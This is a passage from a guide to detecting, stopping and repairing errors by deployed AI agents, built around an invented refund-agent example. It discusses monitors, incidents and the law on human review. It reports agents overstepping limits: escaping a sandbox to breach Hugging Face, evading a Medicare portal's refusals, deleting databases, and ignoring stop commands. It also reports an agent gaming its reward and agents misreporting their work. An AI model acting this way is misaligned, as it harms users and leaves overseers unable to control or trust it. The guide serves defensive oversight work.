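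The monitor's median lead time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures in advance, so it is a poor basis for stopping a run in time. For finding errors in finished work, missed failures matter more, and the monitor missed about 70% of failures even when it had the requirements.

The 82% would not apply to the retailer's refund department, because half the runs in the test had failed and only 1% of the retailer's refunds are wrong. The monitor raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time in the early parts of successful runs. If it did so for 2.5% of the retailer's correct refunds and caught 28.8% of the wrong ones, it would raise about 55 alarms a day, and only six would be right.

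Although only one alarm in ten is correct, the retailer could still use the alarms to choose cases for review. Checking all 55 alarms would cost about €147, and 55 randomly chosen cases would contain only half an error on average.

The retailer should keep sampling at random, though. The cases that a systematic fault affects tend to look alike, so a monitor will probably flag many of them or almost none. With a recall of 28.8%, the monitor may therefore reveal some faults on the first day and never reveal others. Random sampling is slower, but it doesn't depend on the monitor detecting the error.

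A monitor that checks only results can also miss problems in how an agent produced them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent in training that copied the program it was supposed to recreate. The scoring software recorded a success and rewarded the agent.

### Which controls could have reached the errors

Wang and colleagues assessed which kinds of control could have detected the error in each of their 95 failed runs and acted on the part of the system that contained it. More than one kind could qualify for the same run. The refund examples in the table are invented.

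| Control | Refund example | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | Notices that the message is about a kettle and the order is for a coat | 74% |
| Terms of the task fixed at the start | Ties the request to a kettle, so a coat cannot settle it | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world | Asks the customer for her order number | 43% |
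| Rule for ending stalled runs | Passes a case to staff after three failed look-ups | 40% |
| Source stored with every fact | Marks the customer as "matched by name only" | 38% |
| Human review | Shows the case to a clerk | 33% |
| Tests | Checks that the refund does not exceed the price | 21% |

The judge comes first because most runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used it. When Wang and colleagues picked the single most direct control for each run, they chose storing sources most often, in 20 runs. In most of those, an agent had made something up, and a rule against storing claims without a source would have kept the agent from storing it.

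These percentages are Claude's judgments from records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A judge could have reached 74% of errors, while a monitor in another study caught 28.8%. The gap gives only a rough idea of how far detection in practice may fall short of the first figure, because the studies used different tasks and the monitor had to decide before it had seen the whole run. Still, the monitor did not always recognise a failure when it had the evidence.

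Human review was never judged the most direct control, but that judgment is especially hypothetical because the runs came from systems with no people in them. It is therefore weak evidence that people add little. For the retailer, the cheapest items in the table are the stored source and the fixed terms. Both also help people who investigate later, because a note reading "matched by name only" directs them to step 2.

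### Complaints and appeals

A customer often knows about errors that nobody at the retailer has noticed, such as a parcel that never came or a refund for someone else's coat. Her complaint can reveal them even when every internal record indicates that nothing went wrong.

Complaints are especially valuable for detecting wrongful refusals. Suppose again that the agent refuses 200 requests a day and 5% of the refusals, or ten, are wrong. If one in five of the wrongly refused customers complains, the retailer hears of two wrongful refusals a day, while the daily random sample of 40 would catch an average of 0.12. But complaints help only if they reach someone with the authority to question the agent's decision.

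Errors in the customer's favour produce few complaints. The other Anna Novak may never notice the €150 that she did not ask for, or may keep quiet about it. Other people do not know that the retailer owes them anything, or give up after one refusal. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how common an error is, and a low number does not show that the work is sound. If staff uphold half of all appeals, that does not mean half of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

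The retailer also needs to record the cause of each complaint it upholds. If a clerk only reverses a wrongful refusal and closes the file, the same error will keep affecting other customers. Sorting upheld complaints by rule, product and carrier would show what they have in common.

The methods can be compared on three faults already described in the refund workflow.

| Fault | Random sample | Independent record | Monitor | Complaints |
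|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong Anna Novak | If the reviewer starts from the message | The warehouse list shows it | If it compares message and order | From the first Anna, after about a week |
| Empty delivery record taken to mean "delivered" | If the sample includes refusals | The carrier's list of lost parcels may show it | If it sees what the look-up returned | From some customers, if staff read them |
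| Outdated refund rule | If the reviewer has the current rule | All the records agree | If it has the current rule | Only from customers who lose by it |

### Hugging Face

Three real cases show how long detection can take and what happens to signals once they exist.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in those tests escaped their closed environment and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The compromise took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

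Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's software used a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the compromise began.

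It had received warnings long before then:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After an internal service failed, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
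- **19 July.** A further alert concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The investigation that followed led to Hugging Face.

The monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but the people who received it had an explanation for it. That explanation was probably easy to accept because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Knowledge of the message board was also scattered. One team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had traced activity to it in June, but OpenAI writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. A deployer can reduce this risk by keeping a single list of unexplained agent behaviour and requiring anyone who dismisses an alert to check the list for earlier entries.

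OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Each company's evidence was ambiguous alone, but by comparing it they established who was responsible.

OpenAI's commercial products use an automated reviewer that was not part of the tests. OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' runs and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is plausible, but investigators already knew these runs were bad, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. After intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

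### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records.

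The delay was much longer than for the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days later. The team found it in a review of billions of past runs prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the error might have stayed hidden for longer.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for certainty can be reasonable when a premature warning would do harm, but an earlier message here would have let the agency examine its own portal in August.

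The email arrived on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Information Age, citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

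Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. Either organisation could have looked for that pattern from the start, since OpenAI had the agent's record and Services Australia ran the portal. A single refusal is unremarkable, because ordinary users also request things they cannot have. A series of refusals followed by success is more suspicious, and software can search for it. For the refund agent, the equivalent might be a payment that fails three times and then goes through after the agent changes the customer's details.

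### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules rather than AI, but it shows that even many signs of error may not be enough. From 2015 to November 2019, the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described in its 2023 report how the scheme worked and who knew of the problem.

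The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so software spread that total evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. The software treated the difference as a debt unless she could disprove it. Staff had previously done much more to check such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay details.

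This was a comparison with an independent record, but both records could be correct because they measured different things. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate, and the government treated it as proof of an error.

Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. From late 2016, large numbers of recipients complained publicly. In 2017, a tribunal ruled in individual appeals that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been published. In 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft opinion, but the department never had the draft finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, also found against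 the practice in 2019.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 11 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | 2015 |
| Earliest signal | Around 26 May 2026 | The portal's refusals in June | Legal advice in late 2014 |
| Who recognised the problem first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Government lawyers |
| Delay | 9 days until OpenAI knew its role | 55 days until OpenAI knew; 84 until it told the agency | More than four years until the practice stopped |

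Better detection would most clearly have shortened the delay in the Medicare case, where nobody seems to have noticed anything at the time. At OpenAI in June, somebody saw the signal but misjudged it. In the Robodebt case, the government had correctly diagnosed the problem before the first debt notice went out, so more sampling or a better monitor would have added little. To act on that diagnosis, officials would have had to admit that a scheme meant to save money was unlawful, and the people who bore the cost had little power to force them to.

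Individual appeals made this worse because a successful appeal removed one person's debt while the calculation that had produced it went on producing others. A refund department could easily repeat this mistake. A deployer can guard against it by sending upheld appeals to someone outside the team that runs the workflow, and giving that person the authority to suspend a rule when several of those appeals have the same cause.

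## Stop a faulty workflow and repair what it did

An agent with a fault keeps repeating it until someone notices and stops the work. The harm it can do in that time has an upper limit:

$$\text{harm} \le r \times T \times h$$

Here r is the rate of actions, such as payments per hour, T is the detection delay, and h is the most harm that one action can do. The limit assumes that every action goes wrong. If only some do, using the rate of wrong actions for r gives a closer estimate. For the outdated refund rule, this estimate is 5 × 30 × €150, the €22,500 calculated earlier. A fault that sent every ordinary refund to the wrong person would cost as much in two hours, because the agent pays about 75 of them an hour.

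T also has to include the time it takes to stop the agent after someone notices the error. For an outage, it has to include the repair time too, since the harm lasts until the service is back. The formula leaves out harm that keeps growing afterwards, such as the trouble caused to a customer who needed her refund to pay a bill.

### 18,000 false messages

Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes how an employee of a major US retailer used an AI agent to automate customer emails. Because its instructions contained a mistake, the agent took less than six hours to email over 18,000 people about refunds and cancellations that did not exist, and thousands of service requests followed. A vice president of Teramind told the story to Bloomberg without naming the retailer. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software, so it benefits from such stories.

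The agent sent at least 3,000 messages an hour. If a person had been required to confirm after the first 500, the agent would have paused within ten minutes and sent no more until someone answered. The total damage would then have depended on whether the reviewer noticed the mistake. If she missed it four times in ten, the average would be 7,500 messages. She would probably do better than that, because comparing a few messages with the orders would reveal cancellations that nobody had made.

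The same executive described an electronics company whose AI tool listed a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours. More than 700 customers ordered it. The company needed a limit on the size of a price change, so that any cut above, say, 30% would need a person's approval. A cap on the number of changes would not have helped, because the tool made only one harmful change and the damage grew as customers placed orders.

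### Controls for each factor

Halving any one of the three factors halves the limit on harm. The figures for the refund workflow below are invented.

| Control | Factor it reduces | In the refund workflow | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on number | Rate | At most 120 payments an hour | Faults at normal speed |
| Staged release | Rate | A new version handles 5% of requests first | Errors that surface after the stage ends |
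| Delayed execution | Delay | Payments leave at the end of the day | Errors that nobody looks for in the queue |
| Stop control outside the agent | Delay | Staff can suspend the agent's access to payments | Damage done by a single action |
| Cap on value | Harm per action | No refund above the price paid | Many small errors |
| Limited permissions | Harm per action | The agent cannot edit refund rules | Misuse of permissions the task requires |
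| Separate backups | Harm per action | The agent cannot delete copies of customer files | Payments and emails |

The table's cap on the number of refunds would limit an agent stuck in a loop to paying out at most €18,000 an hour in ordinary refunds. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer who gave a personal agent access to his text messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. A limit of 20 messages a day would have prevented most of this, and a list of permitted recipients would have blocked the messages to random contacts.

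Staged release means giving a new version or rule a small share of real cases first. Suppose a new version of the refund agent gets 10% of requests wrong instead of 1%. It would make 200 wrong payments a day, worth €30,000 at the ordinary amount, if it handled all 2,000 daily requests, but only ten, worth €1,500, if it handled 100. Reviewers who check 40 of its cases and notice 60% of the errors have about a 92% chance of catching at least one error on the first day at either volume, because that chance depends on how many cases they check.

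A smaller fault that makes 0.5% of refunds wrong would have a 43% chance of getting past those reviewers for a whole week. The stage also has to last longer than errors normally take to surface. The first Anna Novak asked about her money after a week, so a three-day stage would have ended before she complained.

Delayed execution holds actions in a queue before they take effect. Wang and colleagues point out that when an action can wait, this removes the need to undo it. They describe a system called Cordon that checks the queued actions together before releasing any of them. Such a check could detect 40 refunds going to one account, even if each looked normal by itself.

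Holding every message for an hour would only have delayed the harm by an hour unless someone examined the queue. The 18,000 customers were probably best placed to notice the false cancellations, but they couldn't complain about messages they hadn't received. Sending the first 500 messages and holding the rest would have given complaints time to arrive.

### What the agent can reach

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was experimenting with an agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

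The freeze was only an instruction. The agent had direct access to the live data during development because the test and live versions of the application shared one database. SaaStr had not realised this. Nothing stopped the agent before it completed the deletion.

Lemkin then asked the agent whether he could get the data back, and it told him that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback did work. The data had survived in backups, but he nearly gave up on them because he relied on the agent's answer. A deployer should practise restoring from its backups, and should never ask the agent that caused the damage whether repair is possible.

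Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of the development and live databases. Replit now connects its agent's sessions to the development database, so changes there do not directly alter live data. Unlike the warnings in capitals, this separation protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Backups need the same separation. In a marketing post for online merchants, SureBright says a coding agent deleted a company's live database and every backup in under nine seconds in April 2026. A marketing post is weak evidence, but the risk exists wherever one set of credentials can delete both a database and its backups. No person could have intervened in nine seconds, so only limits set beforehand would have helped.

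The outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also began with permissions. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a Financial Times source who said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem without intervention in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the outage reportedly lasted 13 hours.

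Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same could have happened with any developer tool. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

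flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* disputes the word "misconfigured". It cites the Financial Times report that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, with no mandatory review by a second person. If so, the agent's access followed from Amazon's policy and was no slip by one engineer. The dispute matters for blame, but much less for prevention, because on either account the agent could use an engineer's power to delete a live system.

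Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. A second engineer might have questioned the deletion, or might have trusted the agent's diagnosis. A role that cannot delete live environments would protect them even if the reviewer missed the mistake, and engineers could request wider access for the rare job that needs it. Amazon does not explain what ended the outage or what engineers had to rebuild. Repair probably took up most of the 13 hours, since an outage is easy to notice.

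Permissions limit only what the agent itself does. Futurism reports that an in-house agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum in March 2026, without the approval of the employee who had consulted it. A colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta stressed that the agent had made no technical changes. Tighter permissions on the data would not have helped, because a person with legitimate access made the change.

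### A stop that does not depend on the agent

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email, noticed the problem almost at once. In the screenshot that Willison describes, she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 tells it to stop. The agent kept deleting email, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini, the small computer that hosted it. She stopped the agent there by killing its processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

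Yue's stop messages, like her original instruction to wait for approval, worked only if the agent took them into account. It had already lost the original instruction when its software condensed a long history to save space. Killing a process requires no cooperation from the agent. Yue did not say in that post how much mail she lost or whether she recovered it.

She also wrote that the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. That trial could not have exposed the fault, because only her real inbox was large enough to trigger the condensing. A staged release therefore needs to include some of the real work.

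The most reliable way to stop the refund workflow is to suspend the agent's credentials in the payment system, so that no new payment can leave whatever the agent does. The control should also freeze payments already queued and cover every running copy of the agent.

The retailer should let any member of the complaints staff stop the workflow without asking a manager. A mistaken one-hour stop delays about 83 requests, which costs €83 at the earlier estimate of €1 per wait. An hour in which every ordinary refund goes to the wrong person costs €11,250, so stopping is worthwhile even if the chance of such a fault is only about 1%.

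When a fault is small, it is better to stop only the part of the workflow it affects. The outdated refund rule costs the retailer about €31 an hour, less than shutting down the whole workflow would. Staff should be able to suspend that one rule and send the affected requests to a person while the agent handles the rest.

### Why restoring the agent does not undo its actions

Many agent programs regularly save a snapshot of the agent's state, including its plan, its memory and its position in the workflow. After an error, an operator can return the agent to an earlier snapshot. Wang and colleagues judged that this alone would have fixed 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the last four, the error had spread to shared data outside the snapshot.

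Even 35 of 95 is probably too optimistic for a refund department. In 92 of the runs, the agents had changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so there was nothing there to undo. (Like the study's other judgments about controls, these are Claude's and untested.)

If the retailer restored its agent to its state before step 2, the agent would no longer hold the wrong Anna Novak's file, but she would still have the €150 and the confirmation email. The agent would then repeat the name search and find the same wrong customer.

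Repairing a payment or email takes a second action that offsets the first, called compensation. The retailer can ask the other Anna Novak to return the money and send her a correction. Compensation may fail if she refuses or has spent the money, and it rarely removes all the harm. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds one of the charges, because the customer still paid twice in the meantime.

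### Why a restarted agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this with LangGraph, a framework for running agents. LangGraph saves a snapshot after a user approves a payment. The agent sends the payment, but a failure interrupts it before the next snapshot records this. On restart, the snapshot still lists the payment as approved but not yet sent, so the agent pays again without a second approval. An attacker who can cause a failure at the right moment can exploit this.

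A lost reply can cause the same problem. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let a simulated service carry out an agent's request and then cut off the confirmation. When the software simply tried again, it duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The main test used two small models, so the figure may not apply to the agents a large retailer would buy.

Stronger models avoid some of these duplicates by checking before they retry. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes. The most capable models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when only the confirmation was lost, in 56% when the original request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

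Checking the records cannot fully solve the problem of a request that is delayed rather than lost. Suppose the refund agent's payment request times out at 10:00. At 10:01 the agent checks the bank's records, finds no payment and sends a second request. The first request then goes through at 10:02. The records at 10:01 would have looked the same if the first request had been lost, and a second payment would then have been correct.

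Li proves that every method based on checking alone has this flaw unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit, and few services publish one. If the limit is Δ and a completed payment takes up to λ to appear in the records, the agent can safely check after waiting Δ + λ.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the agent's software attaches to a request. A bank that supports these keys carries out the request only once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made keys available for every action that changed something, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. *RetryBench* (2026) reports that none of 432 late retries with the original key produced a duplicate.

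Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can easily change a key by accident because a language model writes the request afresh each time. Ordinary software should therefore create the key from fixed facts, such as the order number and the returned item, and store it before the first attempt. The receiving service must also recognise keys. Only three of the twelve services in Sah and colleagues' main test did, and those three had no duplicates when the software used keys. If a service doesn't recognise keys, asking a person is often the safest response to an unclear outcome.

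### What an action log must hold

An idempotency key prevents a second payment but does not show whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that a system that recorded its actions and blocked duplicates still could not settle uncertain outcomes when researchers switched off the step that compares records after a crash. For the refund agent, this step means asking the bank about every payment whose outcome is unknown.

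Staff can do that only if the log lists those payments. Repair requires the following log entries.

| Entry | Refund example | Use in repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action with exact values, written before sending | Pay €150 to the account on file | Leaves a trace if the agent crashes |
| Idempotency key | Order number and item | Allows a safe retry |
| Outcome | Confirmed, failed or unknown | Identifies payments to check with the bank |
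| Reference from the other system | Bank transaction number | Lets the bank trace or recall the payment |
| Previous value of any changed data | The customer's old address | Lets staff put it back |
| Basis for the action | "Matched by name only"; version of the refund rule | Finds other cases with the same fault |
| Repairs made so far | Correction sent, repayment requested | Prevents a second repair |

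Software outside the agent should write this log, and the agent should not have permission to alter it. The agent's own reports are a poor substitute. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action.

Logging the basis for each action can make a full repair affordable for the retailer. The agent handled 60,000 requests in the 30 days it used the outdated refund rule. If the log omits the rule, staff have to check all of them, at a cost of €160,000, to find 150 wrong payments worth €22,500. If the log records the rule, and the agent applied it to 20 requests a day, staff have 600 cases to check, at a cost of €1,600.

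The same search also finds customers who never complained after the agent wrongly refused them. The retailer should pay them without waiting for an appeal, before it tries to recover money from customers who received too much. Corrections also need the controls described above. A faulty apology to 18,000 people would be a second incident, so the retailer should send only the first few hundred to begin with.

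Before restarting the agent, the retailer has to resolve every unknown payment and confirm that the cause of the fault is gone. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July after making repairs, but its agents reached the internet again the next day. The retailer could first run the corrected agent on the cases that went wrong, with payments switched off, and then give it 5% of new requests.

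## Judge whether a person was really involved in a decision

If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, she may want to know who decided her case. Suppose the retailer replies that an employee did, and the file holds an approval with the employee's name on it. That approval could mean that the employee spent four minutes comparing the customer's message with the delivery record, or that the employee selected fifty refusals from a list and approved them all with one click.

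These cases differ in what the law calls meaningful human involvement, which means that a person had real influence on the decision and did not merely confirm it. Depending on the country, a decision made without it can be unlawful or can give the customer extra rights to challenge it.

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

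Because the rule covers decisions made "solely" by software, an organization might try to avoid it by having a person confirm whatever the software produces. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

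Otherwise, borrowers would have been left without full protection, because a lender often cannot explain the score and the agency could have answered any complaint by saying that it had made no decision.

The judgment matters for workflows because the outcome may be settled well before a person is involved. If the retailer bought fraud scores from another company and its reviewers refused nearly everyone with a bad score, their signatures would be a weak defence. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so a deployer whose reviewers followed the scores less often would have to show what else they considered.

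### Uber's reviewers and Uber's software

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees in its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that they had the knowledge to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

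Drivers can't see how a company reviews their cases, so a dispute like this depends heavily on what the company can show. A deployer that keeps no record of its reviews may lose even if its reviewers were careful.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a wider set of decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The fine was 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to IO+'s *Uber fined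 €825M* (2026).

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber also told reporters that it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the removals over ratings in 2022, and that its policies now include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension.

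Two of the authority's findings apply well beyond Uber. A temporary measure can be significant enough to fall under Article 22, because a suspended driver earns nothing through the app until someone lifts the suspension. And if software alone suspends a driver, letting the driver dispute the suspension later does not mean a person took part in the original decision.

### The British and Californian definitions

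The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. The new text, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

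The UK now allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A minister can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change without a new act of Parliament.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published a draft interpretation. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should meet the following criteria for every decision about a person:

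- She reviews the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
- She takes into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. The retailer's daily sample of 40 cases is a good way to find faults, but under this reading it would not make any of the agent's refusals a human decision, because even those 40 are checked after the agent has closed them.

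One of the ICO's examples meets the test. Software records that an employee has often been late, and a manager reviews the record and decides whether to issue a warning. A contrasting example does not meet it. A bank's software sets credit limits, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

Most refund refusals would probably fall outside these rules, since losing €150 seldom changes anyone's circumstances. But the ICO warns that the same decision can be significant for one person and trivial for another, and advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who would be significantly affected. A customer might also argue that refusing a refund she is legally owed affects her legal rights. The rules would be more likely to apply if the retailer let the agent close accounts for suspected fraud.

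The draft also excludes software that only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The refund agent does something similar when it looks up the refund rule, but it first classifies the reason for the request from the customer's own words, which is closer to an evaluation.

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance was due in the summer and that a statutory code of practice would follow in 2027 at the earliest. Courts will have to take that code into account. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the March text is probably still a draft.

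*AdTech 3.0* covers agents that run advertising campaigns, but much of its approach would apply to other agents. According to Hunton's summary, *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, reviewing a campaign's results afterwards is not enough for meaningful oversight. The organisation should also know what objectives the agent has, what personal data it can reach, what it may do and at which stages a person can step in.

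Under California's regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026, a person is involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the system's output, reviews it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply.

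### What the EU AI Act adds

If a deployer gives a person a real part in a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to it. The EU's AI Act, however, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, education and access to essential services, and adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of this class under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but a refund agent normally would not.

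Article 14 of the Act is mainly addressed to providers. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
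- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

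Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

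Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division of duties. Only the provider has to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, yet the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider has no control over workloads or targets. Awareness may also achieve little, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in evaluating AI output in the 2025 trial described earlier.

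Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove in a dispute, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Planted errors partly solve this problem, since the deployer knows the right answer to each planted case. Spain's AI supervisory agency lists a measure called "forced error" under "awareness" in its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025).

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, anyone who wants to challenge an automated decision in the EU will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

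The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for a dispute. The Uber case concerned incidents from 2018 that were still in dispute in 2026. A deployer that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have none left to show a court. It should keep the record of each significant decision until the deadline for challenging that decision has passed, and then delete the record, because the GDPR does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it.

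### Evidence for each factor

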